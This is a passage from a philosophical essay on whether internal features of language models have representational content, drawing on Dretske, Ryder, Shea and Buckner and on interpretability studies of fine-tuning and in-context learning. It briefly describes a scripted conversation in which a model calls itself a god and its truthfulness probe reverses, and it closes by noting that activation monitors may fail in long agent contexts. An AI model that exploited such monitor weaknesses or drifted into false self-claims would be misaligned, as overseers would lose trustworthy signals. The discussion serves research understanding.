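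That counts in favor of the textual content where beliefs lag behind the facts. But where people report a fact independently and accurately, F explains why their reports agree, and a state that tracks F can predict new reports for that reason. It seems reasonable to say that pretraining selects such a state for tracking F. The Othello and geography experiments don't identify a state of this kind, because neither set varied the facts and the text separately. Researchers could do so with artificial text about an invented world, making the writers' mistakes independent in one version and shared in another.

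### Learning about quarks from books

A person can also learn about something entirely from text. A student who has never done a particle physics experiment might know about quarks only from books. Her examiners give marks for answers that agree with the books, so if the books were wrong, she would get full marks for repeating the mistake. We would still say that she has beliefs about quarks, and that some of them are false.

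An indirect connection to the world does not prevent a state from having content, as Coelho Mollo and Millière argued with the example of enriched uranium. Grindrod accepts this much, because people today can think about Aristotle only because of texts and testimony.

But the student differs from a pretrained model in other ways. She had many beliefs about ordinary objects before she read about quarks, and she can use these to understand that quarks are parts of larger things. She also takes the books to describe something outside themselves. If physicists announced that the books were wrong, she would conclude that she had been wrong too, even though her answers had agreed with the books. The loss has no counterpart to this, since correctly predicting a false sentence still counts as a correct prediction.

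The student is a problem for Dretske as well. If recruitment depends only on what earned the marks, the content of her state should be "what the books say about quarks". To avoid this, Dretske would have to appeal to the student's other beliefs or to the people she learned from, and neither is part of his simple account of the rat. Someone who argues that a pretrained model lacks content because it learned only from text therefore needs to say which of these the student has and the model lacks.

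### Adding reward to pretraining

Pretraining doesn't have to consist of prediction alone. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, describe a method that adds reinforcement learning to its last phase. The model reads part of an ordinary document, writes a passage of reasoning, which they call a thought, and then predicts the next token. The reward is

r = log p(x | context, thought) − log p̄(x | context),

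where x is the token that actually comes next, p is the probability the model gives it after the thought, and p̄ is the probability that a slowly updated average of recent versions of the model gives it without one. Training makes thoughts with higher rewards more likely. No person or program checks whether a thought is true.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied RLP to Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose average score on a set of mathematics and science tests rose from 30.3% to 36.0%. Ordinary further pretraining on the same tokens raised it only to 30.9%. After all the models had gone through the same later training, the RLP model still scored higher, at 42.5% against 39.9%.

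RLP resembles the rat's learning more closely than ordinary pretraining does. The model produces a thought, M, which becomes more likely because of its results. A state C could come to control M because C indicates a condition in which that kind of thought is useful. But success is still measured by how well the model predicts the text. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that the expected reward for a thought equals the amount by which it reduces the average prediction loss.

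Suppose a document names Sydney as the capital of Australia and, without a preceding thought, the model would give "Sydney" a probability of 0.1. A thought that people often confuse a country's largest city with its capital might raise this to 0.3, for a reward of ln 3, or about 1.1. A thought that the capital is Canberra might lower it to 0.02, for a reward of about −1.6. Both thoughts are true, but only the first helps the model predict the document's mistake.

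What the reward depends on matters more for content than whether a stage of training uses reward. When a document contains a correct calculation, RLP rewards thoughts that lead to the right answer, and could select states that track whether each step follows. But if the document contains a misprint, RLP rewards thoughts that lead to the misprint.

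## Theories built on correlation structure and prediction error

The philosopher Dan Ryder, in *On thinking of kinds* (2006), objects to theories like Dretske's because people can acquire new representations through observation alone. Dretske's rat learns because food follows some of its actions, but a child at a window can learn what birds are like just by watching them. Buckner makes the related complaint that psychologists who study animals rarely describe simple conditioning in terms of representation, and reserve that description for more flexible behavior. Ryder and Buckner both developed theories for learners that find out which things go together and what comes next. Most of a language model's training is closer to this kind of learning than to the rat's.

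### Cells that learn to agree

Ryder imagines a machine that takes in an object, makes a mould of it, shrinks the mould and fills it with plastic. If someone lets the machine loose and it happens to take in Charles Lindbergh's airplane, it produces a model of that airplane, even though nobody intended it to. The model's content depends on the object used as its template and on the machine's design. The machine is designed to copy shape, not density, so the model can be wrong about the airplane's shape but not about its density. If part of the machine breaks and leaves a lump on one of the model's wings, the model misrepresents the airplane's wing.

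For Ryder, the cerebral cortex is a model-making machine that evolution designed, and it copies patterns of correlation. He relies on a theory of how cortical cells learn, which Favorov and Ryder set out in *SINBAD*. The commonest type of cortical cell collects its inputs through several main branches, called dendrites. According to the theory, each dendrite adjusts its connections until it contributes an equal share of the cell's activity. As a formula, the rule is roughly

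Δw = η(A/n − a)x,

where w is the strength of a connection, x is its input, a is the dendrite's activity, A is the whole cell's activity and n is the number of dendrites.

Suppose a cell has two dendrites, one connected to a detector for green balls and the other to a detector for whistles. If a ball and a whistle coincide, each dendrite might contribute 40 units, and nothing changes. If the ball then appears alone, the first dendrite contributes all 40 units when its equal share would be 20, so its connection weakens. Balls and whistles are unrelated, so both connections eventually fade. But if the first dendrite also has an input from a beak detector and the second has one from a feather detector, those inputs are usually active together, so their connections survive and the cell ends up responding to birds.

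Beaks and feathers go together because birds share an evolutionary history. Ryder calls whatever explains such a cluster of properties a source of correlation. A cell represents the source that explains how its dendrites came to match. Animal species, water, screwdrivers and individual people are all sources of correlation. Cells also receive inputs from one another, so a cell tuned to tigers can respond when only a footprint is visible.

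The theory allows for errors during learning. In Ryder's example, a cell is gradually tuning to cats when a dog that looks like a cat activates it. Three of its dendrites match and two do not, and the rule makes one of those two more responsive to dogs. Later encounters with cats reverse the change. The dog affected the cell but doesn't explain its success at matching, so the cell represents cats and misrepresented the dog. If dogs had gone on to explain the matching, the cell would have come to represent dogs. If cats and dogs both explained it, the cell would be "equivocal", representing two kinds as one.

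This also gives a definite answer for the bird that met 95 monarchs and 5 viceroys. Suppose one dendrite responds to the wings and another to the foul taste. Their responses match for the monarchs but not for the viceroys, which have the wings without the taste. Monarchs therefore explain the matching, and the cell misrepresents the viceroys.

Ryder treats the planet whose lakes hold a different liquid in a similar way. A cell on Earth became tuned to water because water's chemical structure explains why its clarity, liquidity and other properties occur together. If the cell's owner moved to the other planet, the cell would respond to the new liquid and misrepresent it as water. An accidental duplicate such as Swampman has cells with no templates, so they represent nothing. Ryder defends this result in *Teleosemantics and Swampman* but allows that people can assign "pragmatic" contents to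 such a creature's states, because its brain still matches its surroundings well enough to guide its behavior.

### What evolution adds

Ryder still has to explain why the cell represents birds and not just beaks and feathers. He reports that Dretske agreed, in correspondence, that his own theory had difficulty with contents of this kind. Ryder answers that evolution favored this kind of cell because it tunes to sources of correlation. A source has many signs, so a cell that has found two is well placed to find others, and the network can detect a bird even when leaves hide its beak. Links between isolated pairs of signs would be much less useful. The cells therefore have the general function of corresponding to sources, and each cell's history determines which source it represents.

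Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, argues that the evolved function is redundant. A cell that came to respond to birds might have come to respond to fish if its random initial connections had been different, and it would have predicted just as well. The function of predicting therefore can't be what makes the cell represent birds. Usher thinks it more plausible that the cell represents birds because it interacted with birds while learning.

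Usher is right that evolution doesn't determine whether a cell represents birds or fish, but Ryder already leaves that to the cell's history. Ryder needs evolution to explain why the cell represents birds rather than signs of birds, and why a dog's effect on a cell that represents cats counts as a disturbance. Without evolution, Usher needs another way to explain both.

Usher's alternative is statistical. A state represents whichever of its causes shares the most information with it, as measured by

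I(C; F) = Σ p(c, f) log₂[p(c, f) / (p(c) p(f))],

where the sum runs over the cases in which C and F do or don't occur. Errors are then a normal result of noisy processing. What matters is how a state responds now, so Swampman's thoughts would have the same contents as his double's. Usher cites cells in monkeys' brains that first responded to cats and later, when the task changed, to animals with long legs. On a historical theory, Usher argues, these cells should still represent cats. But Ryder could reply that cats no longer explain the cells' success.

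The butterfly case is harder for Usher. The bird's state shares about 0.86 bits of information with "monarch" and a full bit with "monarch or viceroy", so on Usher's theory the state has the broader content and the bird makes no errors. Usher could compare only the kinds that the network represents, which would exclude "monarch or viceroy", but then the statistics alone would not determine the content. Ryder had already objected to theories that limit the candidates to categories we find natural, because a theory of content should help explain why we find them natural.

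*Neurosemantics and categories* (Eliasmith, 2005) adds two conditions to a similar theory. A brain state usually depends most closely on other brain states, so Eliasmith considers only causes outside the nervous system. He also compares these causes across all the conditions in which the state might occur. If a cat sets off someone's "dog" state, the state is wrong because overall it depends most on dogs. This works well when the person also has a "cat" state that depends more closely on cats, but that contrast isn't available for a bird with no separate state for viceroys.

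Eliasmith's theory restricts what a feature can represent to causes outside the network. For a language model, these include the text of the prompt, and a feature for birds will usually depend more closely on whether the text is about birds than on any actual bird. The theory therefore seems to have the unwelcome result that the feature represents a topic rather than an animal.

### Content as the destination of learning

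Buckner judges whether a state is in error by how learning would change it. If learning changes the state at all, its content is whatever error correction makes it systematically likely to track better. This is meant to avoid Dretske's choice between strict indication, which leaves too little room for error, and weak indication, which leaves content unsettled.

Buckner explains the idea with Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers's model of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. The model is a neural network that learns to predict the next state of its own input. It has fewer hidden units than inputs, so it can't store every pattern separately, which pushes it to merge patterns that lead to the same result. Prediction errors push it to separate patterns that lead to different results. As an example of such separation, William James described how claret and Burgundy tasted almost identical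 to him until he had practised telling them apart.

An animal might mistake a plastic decoy for a duck. It has learned to expect quacking, so the decoy's silence may lead it to rely more on sound and less on shape. It needs no outside signal that the object was a decoy. Changes that help the internal state it uses to recognize ducks track them better also reduce later errors, so they tend to last, while other changes lead to more errors and further revision. The state can therefore have a definite content even if the animal makes mistakes throughout learning, because correction moves the state toward tracking ducks.

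When Buckner's three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger, she called it a "big kitty". He thinks the mental state she expressed already represented cats, because she would almost certainly learn to exclude tigers from it. He admits that some states may be halfway between two possible contents, and that learning might split them in two. The theory then assigns them no definite content, at least for a while. A frog that never stops snapping at pellets has no content of this kind, because it can't correct the mistake.

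Buckner applies the theory to a long dispute about whether animals understand that others can see. In a well-known experiment, low-ranking chimpanzees tended to take food that a dominant rival couldn't see. Skeptics replied that the chimpanzees might be responding only to the rival's line of gaze. Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Buckner (2016) tried to distinguish the two explanations by testing ravens, which hide food and guard it more carefully when another raven is watching. They first taught the ravens to watch through a peephole as a person hid food, and then to steal it. The ravens later hid food beside an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They couldn't see another raven, so they had no gaze to respond to, but they behaved as if one were watching.

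Buckner takes this to show that the ravens' state represented seeing all along, because they could extend it to a completely new sign. The experiment is good evidence that they weren't relying only on gaze. It is weaker evidence about what the state represented before they learned to use the peephole, because that learning may have changed the state's content instead of revealing it. Buckner's theory rules this out only if the state was already most likely to develop by extending to peepholes.

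### Birds or writing about birds

The words "beak" and "feather" often occur in the same passages. If a language model develops a feature that responds to such passages, what is the feature's source of correlation?

Birds partly explain why "beak" and "feather" go together in text, since people would write differently if birds had fur and teeth. People's habits also matter, because they often mention a bird's beak but rarely the air sacs connected to its lungs. Seeing a bird also depends on an intermediary, the light that reaches the eye. Ryder still says that the person's state represents the bird, because the bird explains why the patterns of light go together. By the same reasoning, the feature can represent birds, because birds help explain why the words go together.

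But writers also create correlations that have no source in nature. In English texts, "owl" often occurs near "hoot" because of what owls do, and near "wise" because of an old literary tradition. Mentions of unicorns go with mentions of horns only because of a tradition. Ryder can count a tradition as a source of correlation, since he allows for things such as coats of arms, whose properties go together because people copy them. A feature that depends on both of the owl correlations might then be equivocal between a bird and a character in stories. What a feature learned from text represents, on Ryder's theory, depends on which correlations training used to build it and on what explains them.

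Buckner's theory also depends on the text. Prediction error moves a feature toward whatever makes the next word easier to predict, which may be a fact or a shared mistake. The theory offers a new way to think about early features, such as the one for "-ans" that Bayazit and colleagues found in a partly trained model. On this theory, if training was turning the feature into a detector of plural nouns, it already represented plurals, and a response to the name "Hans" would have been an error. That reasoning doesn't apply if training was going to replace it with a separate feature, because it was then not becoming a plural detector. Researchers could tell which was happening only by following the individual feature through training.

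A language model has no evolved function, but neither does Ryder's model-making machine, which people designed. In Ryder's terms, the engineers who chose a language model's architecture and loss supplied the general design, and the training data supplied the templates. Engineers may have kept certain architectures because networks that find deep regularities predict new text better, much as evolution, on Ryder's view, kept cells that tune to sources of correlation.

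The general function would still come from the engineers' aims, and Shea set such functions aside as borrowed. Borrowing a function seems less serious than borrowing contents, because no engineer decides that a particular feature is about owls. Ryder, in *Models in the Brain*, suggests that the cortex's design principles may be a stable result of many selection processes, so other species might also have minds of our kind. He also treats SINBAD as only one possible version of the idea, which leaves room for networks with other learning rules.

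### Do networks recover hidden causes?

If prediction tunes states to sources of correlation, a network should develop states that track the hidden causes of its data. Researchers can test this with artificial data whose causes they know. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, used five small random processes, each moving among hidden states and producing a symbol at every step. They combined the five symbols into one of 432 tokens, with nothing in the data to reveal that there were five processes, and trained small language models to predict the next token.

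To predict well, a model has to estimate the hidden state of each process. It could track every combination of states together, which would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or track the five processes separately, which would take 5 × 2 = 10. After training, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the model's activations, compared with the 135 that the joint method would need. Linear regression accurately recovered the estimates for each process. Larger models, which had enough room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results. Even when the processes depended on one another in ways that separate tracking couldn't capture, models first learned to track them separately and then gradually added dimensions.

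*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended this to two processes that influence each other. By the end of training, linear probes explained at least 99.2% of the variation in the correct estimates for each process. Replacing the model's estimate for one process with the estimate from a different sequence moved the model's predictions about 98% of the way to what the new estimate implied. The model was therefore using these estimates, although the same method failed to steer it effectively for some other processes.

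These results are good evidence that prediction alone can produce separate states for separate causes, but weaker evidence that the states represent the causes rather than the data. In the experiments by Shai and colleagues, each estimate of a hidden state corresponds to exactly one set of probabilities for the process's next symbol. A state that tracks the process therefore also tracks what the process will produce next, so the results are consistent with either content. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any pair of interacting data streams can be described as the behavior of two agents responding to each other, so the fit of a two-agent description doesn't show that there were two agents.

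Theoretical work on this question concerns when data determine their hidden causes. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes between getting the same representation from every training run and getting one that matches a hidden part of the process that generated the data. Every run could produce the same representation without that representation matching a hidden part of the process.

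Some networks learn to predict their own internal encoding of one observation from their encoding of a related one, much like Ryder's matching dendrites. They have a similar weakness, since encodings that never change would always match, as would silent dendrites. *DSReg* (2026) describes a theorem by Klindt and colleagues in which a network with an added constraint on its encodings can recover the hidden variables, but only up to a rotation, and provided that the variables follow a certain kind of random process. If the hidden variables were an animal's size and its tameness, one unit might track their sum and another their difference. The network would then have all the information about tameness, but no unit whose source of correlation was tameness alone.

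*Complete or Sparse* (2026) also finds that a network trained on labels generally fails to recover the hidden variables when it has fewer dimensions than there are variables. But further analysis of its activations can still separate the variables if only a few are active at a time and some other conditions hold. Language models probably have far fewer dimensions than there are causes to recover, so a feature that researchers extract this way may be a better candidate for Ryder's theory than a single unit.

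### Similar features in different networks

Comparing networks trained on different data provides another kind of evidence. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow, whether they learn from text or images. If they do converge, a natural explanation is that their shared structure comes from the world, since people's writing habits would not shape a network trained only on images.

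Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the usual measures exaggerate this convergence. Wider networks can score as more similar even when their representations are unrelated, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the data so that, for instance, images no longer lined up with their captions, and measured how much similarity remained by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Different networks still tended to place the same items close together, but not at the same distances. Chance can't easily explain the shared neighbors, because with 1,001 items and 10 neighbors for each, unrelated networks would share only about 1% of neighbors on average.

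Agreement about neighbors is some evidence that different networks find the same sources of correlation. An image model and a text model might both place cats near tigers because the animals really are alike. But people choose what to photograph and what to write about, so some of the agreement could come from their interests. The kind of data also affects what a network finds. In an example from *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), a vision model matches a picture of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same model of car, and both groupings reflect real similarities. As *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes, there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

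### When the weights stop changing

On Ryder's theory, a feature's content comes from training that has already happened, so it doesn't matter that a model's weights stay fixed while people use it. Buckner's theory depends on what learning would do next, though his definition allows a state to have content even if no further revision takes place. But he also holds that if an agent can't improve even when it has strong evidence of its mistakes, its states represent no more than it can tell apart at its best. Like the frog, a model with fixed weights could make the same mistake every time it meets the same kind of decoy.

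Unlike the frog, the model could learn again if someone restarted its training. A person who took a drug that blocked new memories for an hour could still think about ducks, which suggests that a pause in learning doesn't remove content. However, the person's own brain corrects its mistakes once the drug wears off, whereas a separate program has to compute a model's errors and change its weights. Buckner wants content to rest on an agent's own ability to detect its mistakes, so a deployed model has forward-looking content only if the training program counts as part of the same system.

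Further training on text might lead a feature toward what people usually write, while training on carefully checked answers might lead the same feature toward what is true. The feature's content would then depend on which kind of training the company developing the network was more likely to choose, even though the weights and activations today would be identical in either case.

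## Whether content changes with further training or within a conversation

On Buckner's theory, a feature's content depends on training that may never happen. Dretske tied content to past training instead, but he faced a similar problem, because learning can stop and restart, and it isn't obvious which part of it determines content.

Dretske's 1981 theory allows for error only after a child's training ends. Jerry Fodor objected in 1984 that learning has no principled end point. Children mix correct and incorrect uses of a word for a long time and may never stop refining how they use it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal theories recounts.

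The point at which training ends matters because it decides what counts as an error. Suppose a child who has been learning about dogs sees a fox just after training ends and takes it for a dog. The fox would have activated the same internal structure if it had appeared just before training ended, so we could equally say that the child learned "dog or fox". Fodor suspected that we prefer "dog" only because we know what the teacher intended to teach. A theory of content can't rely on the teacher's intention, because that intention already has content.

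In his 1983 summary, Dretske allowed that a child's first concept of water may be an approximation that is refined later. He also gave a test of what the child has learned. Everything the child learns to call water contains oxygen, but so do air and rust, and the child doesn't call those water, so the concept isn't "contains oxygen". The test works well in this case, but it gives the wrong result when a child learning "dog" also responds to foxes, because it implies that the child has learned "dog or fox".

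The 1988 theory gives C its content at recruitment, so it doesn't have to specify when learning ends. Turning on for a fox can therefore be a mistake even during training. Suppose the target in the one-weight network is 1 for dogs and 0 for everything else. A fox that turns C on changes the weight by η(0 − b), which weakens the link, so the link forms because of dogs and despite foxes. This depends on the teacher's labels but not on what anyone meant by them, since a machine that printed the same labels would have the same effect. The reply needs the weaker reading of "indicates", because C no longer correlates perfectly with dogs. It also fails if the teacher mistakes foxes for dogs too, since foxes then strengthen the link.

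Saving a neural network's weights and releasing the model may not provide the end point that the 1981 theory needs, because the release date depends on budgets and schedules, and developers often resume training later.

### Three things that later training can do

Suppose a language model learns a feature C in pretraining that responds to insulting language and is linked to rude replies, because people often answer insults with insults. The developer then trains the model to refuse to continue when a user is hostile. Of 100 messages, 50 are polite, 40 are hostile insults and 10 are friendly teasing. C is active for both the hostile insults and the teasing. Rude replies followed both in the pretraining text, but in the new training the model should refuse to continue only for the 40 hostile messages.

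In the simplest case, C keeps responding to the same messages and gains a new output. In the one-weight network, its link to refusal would settle at 0.8, the share of insulting messages that are hostile. On Dretske's 1981 theory, C's content stays the same because it never depended on the output. On the strict reading of the 1988 theory, the training recruits C a second time, but its content is still "insulting" because C still correlates perfectly with insults. On Shea's theory, the content changes, because C helped the model predict replies by correlating with insults but helps it refuse correctly by correlating with hostility. C's responses to the 10 teasing messages used to be correct and are now errors, though the responses themselves haven't changed.

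Buckner defines content relative to an environment, so on his theory too, the change of training data can affect what C represents. The teasing messages now produce errors, and correcting those errors will probably make C respond less to teasing, so C already represents hostility. But if the developer freezes the lower layers and trains only the output weights, C can't improve. On Buckner's theory, it then represents only what it can already distinguish, which is insulting language. On Shea's theory, it would still represent hostility.

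Alternatively, C's tuning may drift while its link to refusal stays in place. Suppose C gradually stops responding to teasing. If its function was fixed when training first linked it to refusal, C still means "insulting", and this improvement counts as 10 new mistakes. Dretske could avoid this by saying training keeps recruiting C for what it indicates now, but then C no longer gets its content at a single moment. Shea and Buckner can say that C represented hostility throughout the new training and has become better at representing it.

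A fixed function is more useful when the drift is accidental. If training on mathematics happened to make C respond to exclamation marks, we would naturally say that C had become a worse detector of insults. Dretske can say this because C's function comes from the earlier training, but Buckner can say it only if further correction would probably undo the change.

Finally, a new state D, which responds only to hostility, may take control of the refusals, while C still responds to insults but affects nothing. The theories mostly agree on this case. D represents hostility because it has its own history of selection and success. C's correlation with insults no longer explains anything the model does, and error correction can't revise C because its outgoing weight is now 0. The one doubt is whether C keeps its content on Dretske's theory, which ties content to function, since a part can keep a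 function after it stops performing it.

### Features before and after fine-tuning

Which of these changes is most common in real models? Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B with the version that Google trained to chat. Like Bayazit and colleagues, they used a crosscoder, which here gave each feature a separate direction in each model, d_base and d_chat. The lengths of the two directions measure how much each model uses the feature:

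Δ = ½[1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)].

Δ is 0.5 if the lengths are equal and 1 if the base model doesn't use the feature. Minder and colleagues called a feature "shared" if Δ was between 0.4 and 0.6, meaning the shorter direction is at least 80% as long as the longer one. They called it "chat-only" if Δ was at least 0.9, meaning the base direction is at most 20% as long as the chat direction.

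| Class | Number of features |
|---|---|
| Shared | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 134 |
| Base-only | 5 |
| None of these | 11,216 |

By this measure, about 85% of the features were shared and fewer than 0.2% were new. An earlier kind of crosscoder had produced 3,176 chat-only features for the same two models, but a separate check showed that about two thirds of them were also substantially present in the base model. They had appeared to be chat-only because the crosscoder's training loss pushed their base-model directions toward zero. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, similarly warns that apparent differences between models can come partly from how researchers trained the list of features.

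The 134 features include several that respond to requests the model should refuse. One of these normally responds to requests for harmful instructions. When the researchers added it to the activations for a question about making cheese, the model first refused and then gave some general information. Another feature responds when a user says something false, which is very close to C in the Sydney example. Du and colleagues had found that base models already distinguish true statements from false ones, so chat training may have built a more specific state for false claims by a user. About 40% of the chat-only features respond mainly to the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's. A base model would have had little use for those markers, so some of the features may be new simply because chat training introduced the format.

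Minder and colleagues also compared a small model before and after extended reinforcement learning on reasoning, and a chat model before and after medical fine-tuning, and found no new features in either case. This fits Venhoff and colleagues' view that reward mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has. But *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough to detect the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning makes, so Minder and colleagues may have missed some new features.

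A bigger limitation is that the crosscoder assigns each feature a single level of activity for both models. A feature labelled "shared" may therefore respond to different texts in the chat model than in the base model, and one labelled "chat-only" may be an old direction that now responds to new texts. Minder and colleagues say they can't distinguish these cases. The earlier crosscoder did give a hint of drift. It had 109 pairs of features with almost the same direction, one labelled base-only and the other chat-only. In 60% of these pairs, the two features were mostly active in different contexts, as if the chat model had kept the direction but used it elsewhere.

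Results from a different method suggest less stability. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and used the same fixed sparse autoencoder throughout to describe its activations. The autoencoder represents each activation as a sum of a few features from a long list. After training on refusals of harmful requests, the raw activations in a late layer had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the originals, but the feature descriptions had a similarity of only 0.71. For a logical inference task, the figures were 0.96 and 0.56.

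The two kinds of number conflict less than they seem to. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 still differ by 28% of their length. A feature in this autoencoder counts as active only above a threshold, so a modest shift can turn it on or off. The autoencoder also learned its features from the original model, so it may fit the fine-tuned one less well. The 0.56 is therefore not the fraction of features that kept their tuning.

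Chopra found signs of accidental drift. Among sampled features that the main changes turned on or off in the late layer, 5 of 20 after mathematics training and 4 of 10 after the inference task related to computer code, although neither task involved programming. The samples are small, and a language model sorted the features into categories. Chopra also concludes that training on refusals mainly alters earlier layers, but this too rests on the sampled features. Refusal training changed the early and late layers about as much as mathematics training did, as measured by the similarity scores.

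Together, the studies suggest that most directions survive fine-tuning and that wholly new ones are rare. They provide less evidence for distinguishing a new link from a changed tuning, which Dretske, Shea and Buckner would need to do. The clearest case of existing components producing a new output comes from the small networks that Bruijns and colleagues trained, where refusal used the parts that had previously done the copying.

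### Links that last as long as the prompt

A language model can also acquire a new link between C and an output while its weights stay fixed. Suppose a prompt contains two insulting messages, each followed by the made-up label "zig", and two polite ones, each followed by "zag". The user then adds another insulting message, and the model continues with "zig".

Attention makes this possible. At each position in the text, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query at the current position, q, is compared with the key k_j at each earlier position j, and the output is a weighted average of the values v_j:

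output = Σ a_j v_j, where a_j = exp(q·k_j) / Σ exp(q·k_m).

Suppose earlier layers have marked each label's key according to whether the message before it was insulting. C is active for the fifth message and shapes the query, so q·k_j is 2 for the "zig" labels and 0 for the "zag" labels. The two "zig" labels together then receive e²/(e² + 1), or about 88%, of the attention, and their values make "zig" more likely. If someone swaps the labels in the prompt, the same C makes "zag" more likely.

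Bruijns and colleagues observed such a switch in networks that read four examples showing whether to copy the first or the last symbol of a string. The networks applied the right rule to a fifth string at least 98% of the time. When the researchers changed the labels in the examples to fit the other rule, accuracy on the original rule fell to 4% or less. In the networks that had seen both tasks equally often, putting back the original input to the keys in the second layer was enough to restore the original answer.

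Some researchers liken in-context learning to gradient descent, and in a simplified case the comparison is exact. Leave out the exponentials, so that attention computes Σ v_j(k_j·q). Now take a network y = w·x that starts at w = 0, and train it for one step on all the examples, each with an input x_j and a target t_j. The new weights are η Σ t_j x_j, so the prediction for a new input x is

y = η Σ t_j (x_j·x).

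This is the same formula, with x_j as the key, ηt_j as the value and x as the query. One layer of simplified attention can therefore produce the output a network would give after one training step on the prompt. The sum also resembles the covariance in the one-weight network, since C's temporary influence comes from how C and the labels vary together in the examples.

Critics have good reasons to doubt that this describes real language models. The algebra shows that some weights would make attention work this way, but not that pretraining produces those weights. Real models also keep the exponentials and have many layers. Reordering the examples in a prompt can change a language model's answer, even though a sum is the same in any order. The networks of Bruijns and colleagues had already learned both copying rules, so the examples only had to select one.

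### When activations rearrange

A prompt can change a model's internal representations as well as its output. Park and colleagues gave a model long sequences of ordinary words, such as "apple" and "bird", produced by a random walk on a grid with a word at each point. Neighboring words were unrelated in meaning, but as the sequence went on, the model's activations for the words came to reflect their places on the grid.

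Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for a similar effect in conversation. They fitted a classifier to the activations of Gemma 3 27B that separated correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. A prompt announcing "opposite day", with two examples, reversed the classifier's labels. The classifier might have been detecting the answer the model was supposed to give, so they refitted it with opposite-day examples included, to find a direction that separated correct from incorrect answers with or without the prompt.

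They then replayed a scripted conversation in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The new classifier still worked on general questions, but it reversed on questions about the conversation's topic, scoring false answers as more factual than true ones. The model's own accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on those questions and from 99% to 95% on general science questions. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the classifier's verdicts switched back and forth with the speaker. Science fiction stories had much less effect.

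Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role rather than changing its beliefs. They took their measurements after the answer was in the text, so they can't tell whether the direction helps produce answers. But the result is a problem for anyone who assumes that a feature keeps the same content throughout a conversation.

### Trigger, learning or old capacity

The labelled examples in the prompt explain why the fifth message leads to "zig" and not "zag". Ludwig argues that structuring causes are relative to an effect and a background, and on that argument the examples are a structuring cause of the link between the fifth message and "zig". One could instead call the whole prompt a trigger, since training fixed what every state means and the text only determines which states occur. The weights indeed don't change, but this view leaves out how the parts of a prompt relate to one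 another.

Perhaps in-context learning is real learning that confers content for a short time. It meets part of Dretske's test, because C leads to "zig" only because C was paired with "zig" in the examples. However, C already indicated insults, and probably already represented them, so it has gained only an output. The grid is a better candidate for new content, since the state for "apple" comes to carry information about a position that no earlier text mentioned, and the model can use that information to predict the next word. In both cases, though, nothing happens to the model if it gives a wrong answer, such as "zag", so no successful outcome has been stabilized in Shea's sense. That changes if the user replies "wrong" and the model does better on the next message.

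This kind of correction matters even more for Buckner's theory. A deployed model seemed to lack forward-looking content because a separate program has to correct its weights. But if a user explains that an insult was a joke and the model then treats similar jokes differently, the correction happens within the model's own processing, although it lasts only until the conversation ends.

On a third reading, the prompt uses a capacity whose content was fixed in training. The word "here" has a constant rule of use, but the place it picks out depends on where it is said. Similarly, an induction head may represent in every prompt that one token followed another earlier on, while the prompt determines which tokens those are. This reading also explains the chakra conversation well. Pretraining rewards a model for tracking what each speaker believes, since that helps predict what the speaker will say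 next. If the classifier found a state that tracks this, the state was always about the current speaker's view, and it seemed to be about the facts only because the usual speaker is accurate.

The third reading explains most of the evidence, including the rapid switching between two speakers, which would be strange if each turn were a new episode of learning. It is less convincing for the grid. Training supplied a general ability to track which words follow which, but the particular arrangement came entirely from the prompt. The prompt also sets the standard for error. If the model places "apple" beside the wrong word, that is an error because of the grid in the prompt, not because of anything in the model's training. It seems that training fixed the kind of content and the prompt supplied the rest.

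### Agents with notes

Many language models now work as agents on tasks that take more than one prompt, and they keep notes in files that they reread later. Suppose an agent that answers customers' messages writes down that a customer called Lee insults people affectionately and doesn't need to be refused. The agent's weights never change, but its prompt includes the note every morning.

If prompts are only triggers, the note changes how the agent responds to Lee's insults but not the content of C, so a researcher who identified C correctly on the first day could still rely on that a year later. If prompts confer short-lived content, some of the agent's states gain content when it reads the note and lose it when the note is no longer in the prompt. Two copies of one model with different files could then have states that are physically alike but differ in content. If training fixed the general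 content, C has the same content in both copies, but a temporary state such as "this customer is joking" is about Lee in one copy and someone else in the other.

Notes could also supply the success that a single prompt usually lacks. Suppose the agent keeps the notes that lead to good results and deletes the ones that don't. After some months, the note about Lee is still there because Lee really was joking. This is selection by consequences without any change to the weights, and it is closer to the case of Dretske's rat than four labelled examples are. But the selection acts on a sentence in a file together with the model's way of reading it, so the new function may belong to the file and model together and not to any state inside the network.

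On any of these readings, long contexts make it harder to monitor an agent by its activations. Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing the activations in a fixed direction could have opposite effects on behavior at different points in the same conversation. The shifts in the factuality direction were also largest in the 27-billion-parameter model, smaller in the 12-billion one, and slight in the 4-billion one. A detector checked only on short prompts may therefore be least reliable in a large model that has been working for a long time.

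## Whether recruited states are beliefs

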